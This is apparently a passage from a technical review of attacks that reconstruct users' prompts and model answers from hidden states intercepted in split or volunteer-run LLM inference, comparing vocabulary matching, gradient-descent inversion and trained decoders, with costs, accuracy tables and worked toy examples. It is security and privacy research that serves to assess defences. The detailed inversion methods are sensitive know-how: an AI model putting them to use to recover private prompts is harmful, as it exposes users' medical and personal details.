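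SipIt takes longer on larger models with larger vocabularies. In tests with ten-token prompts and model weights rounded to 4 bits, it took 112 seconds per prompt on Mistral 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 549 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. It tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position on both models, which is roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

These times look slow next to the attack by Thomas and colleagues, which recovered 50 tokens in two minutes, or about 2.4 seconds per token. SipIt took about 55 seconds per token on the rounded Llama. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed, but SipIt tried more candidates, and each one took more computation because SipIt also had to calculate a gradient and rank the vocabulary again. For ordinary English on a large model, predicting the next word seems to be the more efficient way to search.

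The advantage probably reverses for unpredictable text. Nikolaou and colleagues ran SipIt on GPT-2 with 100-token prompts, and it took an average of 107 seconds for random tokens, 129 for Wikipedia sentences and 146 for text from GPT-2's training data. A language model's predictions are of little use on random tokens, so the attack that relies on them would have to test close to half the vocabulary at each position. An interceptor looking for passwords or access keys would do better with gradients, or could try the model's best guesses first and switch to gradients if those fail.

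On prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, SipIt's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. Each test takes more computation in a deep layer, but the paper suggests that the search needs fewer tests there.

### Optimising first and testing later

Słowikowski and Majewski published a variant in July 2026 that separates the gradient search from the testing. It first optimises a trial vector for up to *K* steps, then lists the *C* tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the vector and tests them in order of distance. It accepts the first token that reproduces the intercepted state, or the nearest one if none does. The experiments used last-layer states from GPT-2 Small and ten-token prompts. The table gives the results on web text.

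| Setting | Steps (*K*) | Candidates (*C*) | Prompts recovered exactly | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 s |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 s |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 s |

On Wikipedia sentences, the fast setting recovered only 10% of prompts.

The paper attributes the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the longer list of candidates. But the number of steps also doubled, and a separate test with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates reached about 84%, so both changes seem to have helped. A list of 10,000 candidates is about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. If the list included every token, the last stage would be plain vocabulary matching, which would find the right token wherever the vectors are distinct.

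On 100 of the same prompts, SipIt recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token. The new method recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds per token with its baseline setting, and 96% at 30.6 seconds per token with its most accurate one. SipIt is faster because it tests a real token after every step and stops as soon as one matches, while the new method often keeps refining a vector that is already close enough.

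An attacker would therefore choose SipIt. The slower method is more useful for studying which tokens are hard to recover. In the baseline run, 417 of 542 wrongly recovered tokens began with a space, as most words do in GPT-2's tokenizer, and the most frequent failures included "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of common words lie close together, so a small error in the trial vector leads to the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits lie further apart and rarely failed. (Common words also make up much of any English text, so they would top a list of failures even if each were no harder to recover than a name.)

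If the pattern holds for other models, an imperfect attack on the prompt about Anna Berg would be more likely to miss "and" than "HIV". Such mistakes would do little to protect the user, because the words they most want to hide would be among the easiest to recover.

### Where the method breaks down

If the client layers have secret fine-tuned weights, an interceptor who has only the public model will compute the wrong vector for every candidate. The search can still succeed if these errors are small compared with the distances between candidates. If the errors are larger, the search will accept wrong tokens or find no match.

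The method also requires attention that runs in one direction. In a model such as BERT, every hidden state depends on the tokens on both sides, so the interceptor cannot test the first token without guessing the rest. Słowikowski and Majewski leave these models as an open question. This limitation offers little protection because few current text-generation models attend in both directions.

The search also needs a vector for every position. If one is missing, the interceptor has to guess two tokens together to match the next vector, which for Llama means trying up to 16 billion pairs.

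Large noise can make the wrong candidate look right. The limit of *Δ*/2 is for the worst case, where the noise points straight from the right candidate towards a wrong one. Random noise spreads in all directions. If it has a standard deviation of *σ* in each of 4,096 entries, its total length is about 64*σ*, but it moves the vector only about *σ* along the line between any two candidates. An attacker who tests the whole vocabulary and takes the nearest token can therefore tolerate much more random noise than the proof allows, though the search becomes far slower.

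Long prompts are mostly untested. The main experiments stopped at 50 tokens for one attack and 200 for the other, although Thomas and colleagues report that a few trials with more than 200 tokens also recovered nearly everything. If errors are independent and as frequent as in the worst case in their table, the attack would recover about 79% of 4,000-token prompts without a mistake. At 2.4 seconds per token, each prompt would take at least two hours and 40 minutes.

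Longer prompts could also have hidden states that are harder to tell apart. Nikolaou and colleagues found no sign of this in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, where the smallest distance between prompts grew at first and then levelled off. von Strauss found that separation shrank with length in Llama 3 and Qwen, but measured it by dividing the distance between two vectors by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. Long prompts can differ in many places, which lowers the result. A search that compares candidates for a single position is probably less affected.

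An early mistake is more serious, because the search tests every later token with the wrong text before it. If the interceptor in the three-word example picks "pain" instead of "fever" at the first position, then at the second position "no" gives (2, 1) and "fever" gives (1, 2). Neither matches the intercepted vector (1, 0.5), and both are 1.5 away from it in L1 distance, so the interceptor can no longer tell which is right.

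An attacker can easily notice such a mistake without seeing the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski added up the remaining mismatch at each position and found that the total jumped at the first wrong token and kept rising. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by a factor of about ten billion. None of the three published algorithms goes back to correct mistakes, but an attacker could easily add that step by returning to the position where the mismatch first appeared and testing the remaining candidates.

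## Recovering the whole prompt by gradient descent

An interceptor who holds the weights of the client layers can also search for all the tokens of a prompt at once. They start with a made-up input, run it through the client layers and compare the result with the intercepted hidden states. The input consists of vectors instead of words, so gradient descent can adjust it in small steps to bring its hidden states closer to the intercepted ones. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the interceptor replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest.

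SipIt also uses gradients, but only to choose which token to test next. The basic form of whole-prompt descent does not test tokens.

### How the search works

Let *H* be the intercepted states, *F* the client layers and *E* a table of dummy embeddings with one row per intercepted state. The search looks for

*Ê* = the *E* that minimises Dist(*F*(*E*), *H*)

where Dist is some measure of distance between vectors. It then turns each row into a token by projection:

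*x*ⱼ = the token *v* that minimises Dist(*Ê*ⱼ, *e*ᵥ)

where *Ê*ⱼ is row *j* of the result and *e*ᵥ is the real embedding of token *v*.

In the three-word model from the vocabulary-matching example, the words "no", "fever" and "pain" have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), and the one client layer adds half the average of all earlier embeddings to each embedding. For "fever no pain" the client again sends (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (2.25, 2.25). The interceptor starts with (0, 0) at every position, uses half the squared distance as the loss, and moves each vector by 0.5 times the gradient.

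| Position | After one step | Nearest token | After two steps | Nearest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.53, 0.91) | fever | (0.35, 0.93) | fever |
| 2 | (0.78, 0.53) | no | (0.86, 0.38) | no |
| 3 | (1.13, 1.13) | "no" and "fever" tie | (1.52, 1.51) | pain |

Two steps are enough to recover the right words, although none of the three vectors has reached its true value. The projection corrects small errors, so the search does not have to be exact.

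Gradient descent can also lead to the wrong token even when the loss reaches zero. In the earlier example with the tokens 1, 2 and 5, the function (*x* − *θ*)² turns both 2 and −2 into 4 if *θ* is 0. A search for token 2 that starts below zero will end at −2, and the nearest token to −2 is 1. The injectivity theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only real tokens, and a dummy embedding can be any vector. The interceptor can catch the mistake by running the recovered token through the function, since token 1 gives 1 and not 4.

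### ActInv

In May 2026 Fan and colleagues published ActInv, an attack that adds almost nothing to this scheme. It starts from the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens and takes 2,000 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. It minimizes cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The client ran the first five layers of the model.

The tests covered six Qwen3 models and four Falcon3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The prompts were general questions from AlpacaEval, which average 36 tokens, and patients' messages to doctors from iCliniq, which average 112. The table gives precision and recall in per cent for some of the models.

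| Model | AlpacaEval, precision | AlpacaEval, recall | iCliniq, precision | iCliniq, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.83 | 98.54 | 99.81 | 98.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.91 | 99.31 | 99.82 | 99.28 |
| Qwen3 30B | 99.95 | 99.49 | 99.90 | 99.47 |
| Falcon3 1B | 95.69 | 92.25 | 96.81 | 92.10 |
| Falcon3 3B | 97.89 | 95.83 | 98.48 | 96.17 |
| Falcon3 10B | 99.25 | 99.14 | 99.20 | 99.12 |

Precision was above 99% in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The smallest Falcon3 model leaked least, so a bigger model gives the user no extra protection here.

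The medical messages were about three times as long as the general questions but no harder to recover. Fan and colleagues think this is because specialist terms have isolated embeddings, so a slightly inaccurate vector is still closest to the right embedding. That fits what Słowikowski and Majewski found in GPT-2.

### Whether it is cheaper than guessing token by token

Fan and colleagues also argue that ActInv needs much less computation than SipIt. They estimate that ActInv's computation grows with the square of the prompt length and SipIt's with the cube, because SipIt must process a longer and longer prefix as it moves through the prompt.

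The cubic estimate assumes that SipIt recomputes this prefix for every candidate. SipIt could instead reuse the attention keys and values of the recovered tokens, as Thomas and colleagues did, and its cost would then also grow with the square of the prompt length. The published times don't look cubic. In the GPT-2 tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, SipIt took about four to five times as long on prompts of 100 tokens as on prompts of 20, whereas a cubic cost would mean 125 times as long.

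In a direct comparison on Qwen3 8B, SipIt took 4.92 minutes per prompt and ActInv 0.78, and both recovered over 99.6% of the tokens. But Fan and colleagues had cut each AlpacaEval prompt to a tenth of its length because SipIt was so slow, which leaves fewer than four tokens on average. On the full prompts, ActInv took 7.2 minutes, or about 12 seconds per token. (They also estimate 40 seconds for a 100-token prompt. Their own measured rate, 0.2 seconds per token for every 100 steps, comes to about 400.)

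ActInv seems to be several times faster than SipIt in its published form, but it is probably not faster than token-by-token search in general. The attack by Thomas and colleagues took about 2.4 seconds per token, although on different models and with a different set-up.

### Why the search fails in deep layers

An older method, which Song and Raghunathan designed for text embeddings, gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position. A softmax function makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to one, and the dummy embedding is the weighted average of all real embeddings. When Dong and colleagues tried this on Llama 2, it recovered no tokens, even after only two layers.

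Qu and colleagues trace the failure to the softmax, which spreads the gradient so thinly over the vocabulary that each weight hardly moves. Assuming that the entries of the embedding matrix follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, they prove that with high probability

|∂*L*/∂*z*₁| + |∂*L*/∂*z*₂| + … ≤ 4*σ*‖∂*L*/∂*v*‖

where *L* is the loss, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the weights at one position before the softmax, and *v* is the dummy embedding. For Llama 7B they put *σ* at 0.025 and the length of the gradient on the right at no more than 5 in most cases. All the gradients together then come to at most 0.5, and with 32,000 tokens the average is below 0.00002.

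Adjusting the embeddings directly avoids this. Dong and colleagues' version, Embedding Recovery, starts from zeros and takes 50,000 steps by default. On 479 short instructions, it reached an F1 of 88.22 from hidden states taken after layer 2 of Llama 2 and reproduced more than half of the prompts exactly. After layer 8, the F1 was almost the same, but it reproduced only 6% of the prompts exactly. For example, the date "2/2/2017" came out as "två017". After layer 16, the F1 was 7.56 on 200 of the prompts.

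In deep layers the gradient has the opposite problem and becomes too large, because it passes back through every client layer and each layer multiplies it. Dong and colleagues measured gradients with a length of around 10¹² after eight layers, equivalent to growth by a factor of 32 per layer. They conclude that the search then settles on vectors that resemble no real token. The size of the gradient is probably not the whole explanation, because their optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. A gradient that changes abruptly from one step to the next would still send the search in the wrong direction.

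Their remedy, Token Basis Selection, builds each dummy embedding from a fixed set of directions. A singular value decomposition of the embedding matrix yields 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and every embedding in Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B is a weighted sum of them. The attack adjusts those weights and computes the dummy embedding as

*ŵ* = (5/*π*) arctan(*zB*)

where *z* holds the 4,096 weights and the rows of *B* are the directions. The arctangent keeps every entry of the embedding between −2.5 and 2.5. With this change, the gradients after layer 8 stayed close in size to those after layer 2.

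Dong and colleagues stress that the attack searches over about 4,000 weights per token, while the older method needs more than 120,000 for Llama 3. This explains its advantage over the older method, but not over Embedding Recovery, which also adjusts just 4,096 numbers per token. Changing to perpendicular directions doesn't alter the length of a gradient either, so the improvement over Embedding Recovery more likely comes from the arctangent, which weakens the gradient wherever an entry becomes large.

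The table gives the results for the short instructions on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

| Layer | Method | F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 88.22 | 52.6% |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 87.86 | 6.1% |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 82.61 | 48.2% |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 69.13 | 31.7% |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 75.32 | 27.4% |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 55.97 | 4.0% |

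At layer 8, Embedding Recovery has the higher F1, but Token Basis Selection recovers eight times as many prompts exactly. Its inexact recoveries are worse on average than Embedding Recovery's.

### Long prompts and the errors that remain

Dong and colleagues then attacked the middle layer of Llama 3 8B with the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections. Using cosine distance and a smaller learning rate, they reached an average F1 of 97.88 for questions about mental health, 96.7 for medical questions, and between 92 and 95 for programming tasks. Every recovered prompt contained at least one error. The same attack on Qwen2.5-Coder exactly recovered half of the long programming prompts in one collection and 64% in another. The two models have similar widths and numbers of parameters, so they suspect the difference comes from a constant that Qwen adds in its attention step, but they haven't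 tested this.

The 4,112-token medical prompt, reconstructed with an F1 of 86.88, is a man's account of living with herpes. The reconstruction has many wrong verb forms and stray fragments of other languages. Its first lines still correctly give his diagnosis and say that he received it about three years earlier, so the errors don't protect his privacy.

Another kind of error is harder to notice. In a 384-token message about a family quarrel, "ex-boyfriend" came out as "ex-boy boyfriend". The tokenizer had split "boyfriend" into "boy" and "friend", and the search replaced "friend" with "boyfriend", whose embedding was nearest to the optimised vector. The embedding of "friend" was the third nearest.

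The mistake makes no difference in that message, but in a sentence about a friend it would falsely imply a love affair and still read naturally. Tokens with similar embeddings often have related meanings, so these errors tend to preserve the topic but may change the facts. An interceptor who sees a Korean fragment in an English sentence knows that something is missing, but has no reason to doubt a plausible word. These errors give the user little protection, because the topic is often what they wanted to hide, and a false detail could also harm them if the interceptor believes it.

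The interceptor could easily have corrected "boyfriend" to "friend" by running the three nearest tokens through the client layers and checking which result best matched the intercepted state.

### Testing the nearest candidates

Qu and colleagues built their attack around tests of this kind. It has three steps:

1. Constrained optimisation: adjust the dummy embeddings for 2,000 steps, with a penalty for any embedding that strays from the embeddings of real tokens.
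2. Semantic speculation: working from left to right, list the ten tokens nearest to the optimised embedding at each position and add the ten that a smaller language model, Llama 7B, considers most likely to come next.
3. Activation calibration: run each listed token through the earlier layers after the tokens already recovered, and keep the one whose hidden state is closest to the intercepted one.

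The first step minimises

‖*F*(*E*) − *H*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ minₜ ‖*E*ᵢ − *e*ₜ‖²

where *E*ᵢ is the dummy embedding at position *i*, *e*ₜ is the embedding of token *t*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker does not know the right token, so the penalty uses the distance to whichever token is nearest at the time.

The last step is vocabulary matching with a list of at most 20 tokens instead of 32,000. The two sources of candidates complement each other because a language model can often predict the common words whose embeddings are easy to confuse, while surnames are hard to predict but have more distinctive embeddings.

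The main test used 150 airline reviews and Llama 65B, which has 80 layers. Four machines each ran part of the model, and the attacker ran the last one, so the intercepted states came from layer 60. The table shows what each part of the attack contributed. An entity is a name or similar key term, and it counts as recovered only if all its tokens are right.

| Optimisation | Choice of tokens | Tokens correct | Entities complete |
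|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | Nearest embedding | 38.5% | 4.0% |
| With penalty | Nearest embedding | 54.9% | 19.0% |
| Without penalty | Candidate tests | 65.1% | 26.7% |
| With penalty | Candidate tests | 88.4% | 66.1% |

Even the full attack missed a third of the entities. Many names consist of several tokens, and if each token has an 88.4% chance of being right, a three-token name is recovered in full only about 69% of the time.

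In one published reconstruction, of a passenger's flight review, most of the errors are in the opening sentence. The flight number "JP650" became "pp250" and the date "28th August" lost its first digit, and these are the details that would best identify the passenger. Nearly everything after that sentence is correct, including the pillow and blanket that the crew offered. The errors may cluster at the start because the language model has little context there.

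The attack recovered the rest of the prompt despite those early mistakes, even though a wrong token disturbs the comparison at every later position. It always takes the best of about 20 candidates, and the right token can still be the best when none of them fits exactly. A search that accepts only close matches could have stalled at those later positions.

Qu and colleagues also tested the grey-box case, with a secret LoRA adapter. They first assumed that the adapter changed nothing and recovered a rough prompt. Then they held the prompt fixed and adjusted an estimated adapter to fit the hidden states better. They repeated both steps five times. This recovered 85.4% of the tokens on Guanaco 65B and about 90% on two 30-billion-parameter models, so the secret adapter reduced recovery by only a few percentage points.

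Dong and colleagues had less success without the exact weights. They trained a copy of Llama 3 to imitate the hidden states of two related models, then ran Token Basis Selection on the copy. On mental health questions, the best F1 was 43.35 for a version with extra medical training and 30.76 for Llama 3.1. The results are not directly comparable, but Token Basis Selection does not test candidates to correct its errors, and the imitation introduces more errors.

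### Recovering the answer as well

*From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) presents PIDI, an attack on the U-shaped layout, where the client keeps the last layers as well as the first. PIDI recovers the prompt and the answer together.

In the tests, the client ran the first four and the last four layers. It had fine-tuned the whole model on private data, with the server's help, and kept its own fine-tuned layers secret. The server had the original versions of those layers. It received vectors from the client's first layers and sent vectors back for the client's last layers. The vectors it received cover the prompt and all of the answer except its final token.

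The attack begins with a rough guess at the text. To guess the answer, it runs the vectors the server returned through the original last layers. Fine-tuning changes those layers only slightly, so the original layers often pick the same tokens as the client's version. To guess the prompt, it uses a small decoder that the attacker trained on 50 example texts.

Gradient descent then improves the guess, using the original first layers and the vectors received from the client. It works on one block of 50 tokens at a time. No hidden state depends on later tokens, so the attack can finish a block, hold it fixed and move on to the next. A final round adjusts all blocks together.

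The table shows BLEU scores for 200 test prompts per dataset. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The first number in each cell is for the prompt and the second is for the answer.

| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.844 / 0.891 | 0.873 / 0.893 | 0.877 / 0.907 |
| Medicine | 0.951 / 0.851 | 0.931 / 0.831 | 0.945 / 0.658 |
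| General | 0.857 / 0.895 | 0.953 / 0.916 | 0.996 / 0.975 |

Keeping the last layers on the client therefore hid very little. For the finance questions, applying the original last layers recovered the answers with BLEU scores of at least 0.8, without gradient descent. A user who asks whether Anna Berg can take ibuprofen with her HIV drugs would probably expose both the question and the advice.

Working in blocks helped most with recovering the prompts. On Llama 3 8B and the finance questions, it gave a prompt score of 0.873, compared with 0.579 for adjusting all tokens together from the same starting guess. The full attack, PIDI, was not always the best. For the medical answers from Qwen2.5, it scored 0.658, while a simpler variant scored 0.847.

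### What a deeper cut costs the attacker

All of these attacks do worse as the client runs more layers, but by very different amounts.

| Attack and model | Measure | Early cut | Later cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActInv, Qwen3 0.6B, half of the transmitted values set to zero | Recall | 98.9% after 2 layers | 69.8% after 7 |
| PIDI, Llama 3.2 3B | BLEU for the prompt | 0.954 after 3 layers | 0.623 after 6 |
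| Token Basis Selection, Llama 2 7B | F1 | 82.6 after 8 layers | 56.0 after 32 |
| Qu and colleagues, Llama 65B | Tokens correct | 93.2% after 16 layers | 87.5% after 64 |

ActInv lost 29 percentage points over five layers, though a defence made its task harder. The attack with candidate tests lost less than 6 points over 48 layers. Candidate tests add little near the start of the model. On Qwen3 8B with a cut after five layers, Fan and colleagues measured an average of precision and recall of 99.5% for ActInv, 98.5% for the attack by Qu and colleagues and 88.3% for Token Basis Selection.

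In the PIDI tests, a later cut protected the answer much less than it protected the prompt. When the number of layers at each end rose from three to six, the score for the answer fell only from 0.946 to 0.828. The attacker can read much of the answer with the original last layers, so recovering it relies less on gradient descent.

A deeper cut also means each step needs more computation, because the attacker has to run all the client layers forwards and backwards. For 60 of the 80 layers of Llama 65B, the weights alone take about 98 GB of memory at two bytes per number. That is an obstacle for a volunteer with one graphics card, but not for a company that already runs such models. A phone or laptop could not run that many layers, so its owner would have to cut the model after the first few, where the attacks work best.

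Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline with depth: each layer loses some information about the prompt, and the search becomes harder. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that the search is the cause. Token Basis Selection reached a higher F1 at layer 24 of Llama 2 than at layer 16. The model computes layer 24 entirely from layer 16, so layer 16 must contain at least as much information about the prompt. Its lower score must come from the search, which stopped improving after 20,000 steps at layer 16 but kept improving until 30,000 at layer 24.

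Other comparisons support this. In tests by Qu and colleagues, a better attack on the same intercepted vectors raised the share of correct tokens from 38.5% to 88.4%. Gu and colleagues also tried plain gradient descent without their starting guess, and it scored between 0.002 and 0.27 on prompts after four layers. ActInv, which also uses plain gradient descent, recovered over 92% of the tokens after five layers, using more and larger steps and the exact weights. Vocabulary matching, which doesn't use gradient descent, lost almost no accuracy with depth.

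A low score for one of these attacks at some layer is therefore weak evidence that a cut there is safe. The interceptor can notice the mismatch and try another method. The attack needs no further contact with the client, so anyone who stores the vectors can also wait for a better attack.

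## Training a decoder on intercepted hidden states

Vocabulary matching and gradient descent both require the interceptor to run the client layers, or a close copy of them, on guessed text. An interceptor who has no copy can learn from examples instead. The attack has three steps:

1. Collect pairs: put known text through the victim's client layers and record the hidden state for each token. The interceptor must be able to submit text and see the resulting vectors.
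2. Train a decoder, a separate and usually much smaller model, to turn the hidden states back into tokens. This takes some computing power but no further access to the victim's model.
3. Run the decoder on the victim's intercepted vectors, which should come from the same layer as the training pairs.

Collecting pairs is easy for peers in a volunteer network and often possible for an outside auditor. It is hardest for a server operator whose user has fine-tuned the client layers and keeps them secret. That operator would need pairs from another source, such as a conversation the user later published.

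The three-word model from the earlier examples shows why this can work. The interceptor submits each word by itself and sees that "no" gives (1, 0), "fever" gives (0, 1) and "pain" gives (2, 2). The victim then types "fever no pain", which produces (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (2.25, 2.25). The nearest recorded vectors are those for "fever", "no" and "pain", so the interceptor can read the prompt after only three queries, without knowing what the layer does.

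The decoder fails when earlier words move a word's vector too far from its recorded vector. In "pain no", the second vector is (2, 1), which is closer to the recorded vector for "pain" than to the one for "no". An interceptor who had also recorded "no" after "pain" would identify the word correctly. Recording each word in more contexts therefore makes the decoder more accurate.

### Three attackers in a volunteer network

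Real models behave much like this example. Luo and colleagues plotted hidden states from layers 6 and 16 of Llama 3.2 for the words "the", "and", "one" and "which", and found that each word formed its own cluster, whatever text came before it. They therefore treated the attack as a classification problem that maps one hidden state to one token from the vocabulary.

The decoder is a plain six-layer network that handles each vector separately, so a mistake at one token does not affect the next, and prompt length doesn't matter. It also works on BERT, where attention runs in both directions and vocabulary matching fails.

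Researchers tested three attackers on a local network built like Petals. Each attacker sends queries from its own client and records the vectors that reach the layers it hosts. Other users' requests pass through the same layers.

The best-equipped attacker can make unlimited queries and has the same kind of text as the victim. About 200 examples of each token were enough to train a good decoder. For Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, this took 2.4 million tokens of queries, which Luo and colleagues estimate would cost $3 to $6 at late-2024 commercial prices.

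Another attacker also has unlimited queries, but its training text is of a different kind from the text it wants to recover. A decoder trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of the tokens in other Wikipedia text from layer 32 of GPT-2, but only 61% in a collection of reading-comprehension questions. About a quarter of the tokens in those questions had never appeared in the training text. The attacker therefore puts each missing token at the end of 256 random strings of other tokens. The strings are nonsense, but their vectors cover the region where the real ones fall. This raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points in most tests, but it took 73 million tokens of queries, about 30 times as many as the first attack.

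The weakest attacker has few queries and no text at all. They can start with a single example of each token, by sending the whole vocabulary through the model in random order. For Phi-3.5 that is 32,064 tokens, or 4 to 8 cents' worth. One example per token is too little to train a good classifier, so the attack proceeds in stages:

1. Compare each intercepted vector with the recorded examples. Accept the nearest token only if it is clearly closer than the alternatives, and add the accepted vector to the examples.
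2. Train a decoder on the enlarged set, accept its confident answers, and repeat.
3. Fill each remaining gap with one of the five nearest tokens, using a language model such as GPT-2 to find the combination that reads best.

The victims' own traffic thus supplies part of the training data.

The table gives the share of tokens recovered from GPT-2, in the 36-layer version.

| Attacker | Test text | After layer 1 | After layer 19 | After layer 36 |
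|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited queries, matching text | Wikipedia | 99.7% | 99.1% | 94.1% |
| Unlimited queries, other text | Prompts with personal details | 92.6% | 91.4% | 83.9% |
| Eight examples per token, no text | Wikipedia | 99.3% | 70.1% | 20.3% |

Luo and colleagues summarise the accuracy of the first two attacks as above 90% and that of the third as typically above 50%, but both figures are too high for the last layers. The third attack works well at an early cut, even with a single example per token. It recovered 87.5% of Wikipedia tokens after the first layer of Llama 3.2, but only 51.2% after layer 9 and 12.7% after layer 16, the last layer. In deep layers the clusters spread out and overlap, so the attacker needs more examples to tell them apart.

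These scores can also make a reconstruction look worse than it is. One victim asked when the word "Slavs" was used in the national anthem of Yugoslavia. The attack, using one example per token and a cut after layer 19 of GPT-2, returned a question about when the statement "S1 Slaves" was used in that anthem. Average accuracy in this setting was 53%. Some of the errors in the reconstruction were only in capitalization, such as "The" for "the".

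The attacker with unlimited queries and unsuitable text recovered personal details even from the last layer of Llama 3.2, including the name "Olena Henricksen" and the date "07 November 1960". Vec2Text, an older method for inverting text embeddings, kept the general subject of the second prompt but gave the date as "January 1, 2020".

### Identifying the model and translating its states

Dong and colleagues start one step further back, with an attacker who can query the model but doesn't know which one it is.

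Dong and colleagues first check whether the target is related to a public model. For each candidate model, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then rebuilds it. Fine-tuning changes hidden states only slightly, so an autoencoder trained on Llama 3's hidden states rebuilds those of its descendants well and those of unrelated models badly. The attacker queries the target and finds which autoencoder has the smallest error. If every error is above a set threshold, the target is probably unrelated to the candidates. Dong and colleagues tested this on about 200 models derived from Llama 3, including merged models and adapters. A set of three autoencoders also distinguished descendants of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 almost perfectly.

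An attacker who knows the target's model family can train a copy of the target and run Token Basis Selection on it. This attack did even worse on programming tasks than on mental health questions. Training a copy instead of using the public Llama 3 raised the F1 from 18.56 to 29.60 when the target was a medical version of Llama 3, but only from 15.63 to 16.74 when it was Llama 3.1.

Their other method doesn't need a related model. It treats the hidden states as a foreign language and trains T5, a small model often used for translation, to turn them into English. An added layer converts the vectors to the width T5 requires. Unlike the classifier of Luo and colleagues, T5 processes all the vectors together and generates the text from beginning to end.

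For short prompts, Dong and colleagues trained T5 on hidden states from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts from Instruction-2M, a large collection of instructions. They then tested it on prompts from that collection that they had not used in training, and on prompts from two other collections.

| Test text | Average length | F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-2M | 26 tokens | 96.87 | 61.4% |
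| NoRobots | 89 tokens | 65.76 | 13.0% |
| SyntheticGPT | 177 tokens | 72.90 | 0% |

On matching text, the translator did better than any of the same group's white-box attacks on short instructions. It did much worse on the other collections. Length cannot be the only reason, because F1 was higher for the 177-token prompts than for the 89-token ones.

Dong and colleagues explain the dependence on training text with Bayes' theorem. The translator looks for the text *x* that maximises

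*p*(*h* | *x*) × *p*(*x*)

where *h* stands for the hidden states. The first factor measures how well the text fits the vectors, and the second how likely the text was in the first place. T5 learns the second factor from the attacker's own examples. If these resemble the victim's prompts, they help to settle doubtful words. If not, they pull the answer towards the wrong text.

This probably explains why code was so difficult. For longer prompts, the team trained T5 on 9,485 general examples from NoRobots and tested it on the 100 longest prompts from each of two collections, one on mental health and one on programming. With Llama 3 8B, the F1 score on the mental health prompts was 88.77. On the programming prompts, T5 could not produce meaningful text from the hidden states of Llama 3.1, and in one case it turned a database table into a long row of unknown-token markers. Results were better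 with the larger Llama 3.3 70B, where F1 reached 90.75 for mental health and 60.44 for programming.

The translator also makes different mistakes from gradient descent. Its output is fluent but sometimes omits whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of the prompt, and these could contain important details such as a diagnosis. An interceptor can tell that text is missing because the client sends one vector per token, so the reconstruction would have fewer tokens than there are vectors.

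The attacker may not need to query the victim's model. A decoder trained on Llama 3.1 reached an F1 of 78.56 on mental health questions put to Llama 3. Secret fine-tuning of the client layers might therefore give less protection against a trained decoder than against attacks that recompute the hidden states, though the test covered only one pair of closely related models.

### A decoder trained on 880 tokens

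Cunningham tested a much smaller decoder against a system that runs Mistral 7B across a home computer and a cloud server. The decoder is a three-layer network that takes one vector at a time. The training set had about 880 pairs, each a vector and its token, from general, medical, legal, conversational and programming text, and the test set had 221 pairs. "Top five" in the table means the right token was among the decoder's five best guesses.

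| Client layers before the cut | Right token | Right token in top five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 44.8% | 56.6% |
| 8 | 34.8% | 46.2% |

Always guessing common tokens would score about 3% to 5%. Results varied by about 10% between runs, so the small rise from four to six layers could be due to chance.

Cunningham calls these figures a lower bound on vulnerability, because a real attacker could easily do better. The decoder ignores neighbouring words, which often narrow down what a token can be, and training it on 10,000 or more pairs would probably raise its accuracy.

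Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and 880 pairs can include fewer than 3% of them, so the decoder has no examples to learn the rest from. That would explain why allowing five guesses instead of one hardly helped with two client layers. The decoder's correct answers are probably mostly common words and punctuation, so this particular attacker would learn less about names and diagnoses than one would expect from the 58.8% figure.

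Cunningham made the training pairs with the system itself. A real server would have to get them some other way.

Cunningham also concludes that adding client layers was the most effective defence in these tests. Experiments by Luo and colleagues suggest that it works mainly against attackers with little data. When their decoder was trained on plenty of examples, its accuracy fell by less than 6 percentage points between the first and last layers of GPT-2, but with few examples it fell steeply. A later cut therefore seems to increase the number of pairs an attacker has to collect, which is a weak obstacle where it is easy to make many queries.

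### A study that found little leakage

Yao and Li, by contrast, find in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?* that, in most situations, an honest-but-curious server cannot reconstruct the user's text.

Their study covers training, not inference. The client sends hidden states for private training text, the server sends back gradients, and both keep updating their layers. The server has the public weights the client started from but not the client's later updates.

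They did not test trained decoders. They argue that a server operator has no text resembling the user's, and that if it did, the user's privacy would already be lost. Luo and colleagues' results contradict the first part, since their attackers did well with unrelated text or none. The second part isn't convincing either, because a server operator can know what medical questions usually look like without knowing that Anna Berg has HIV.

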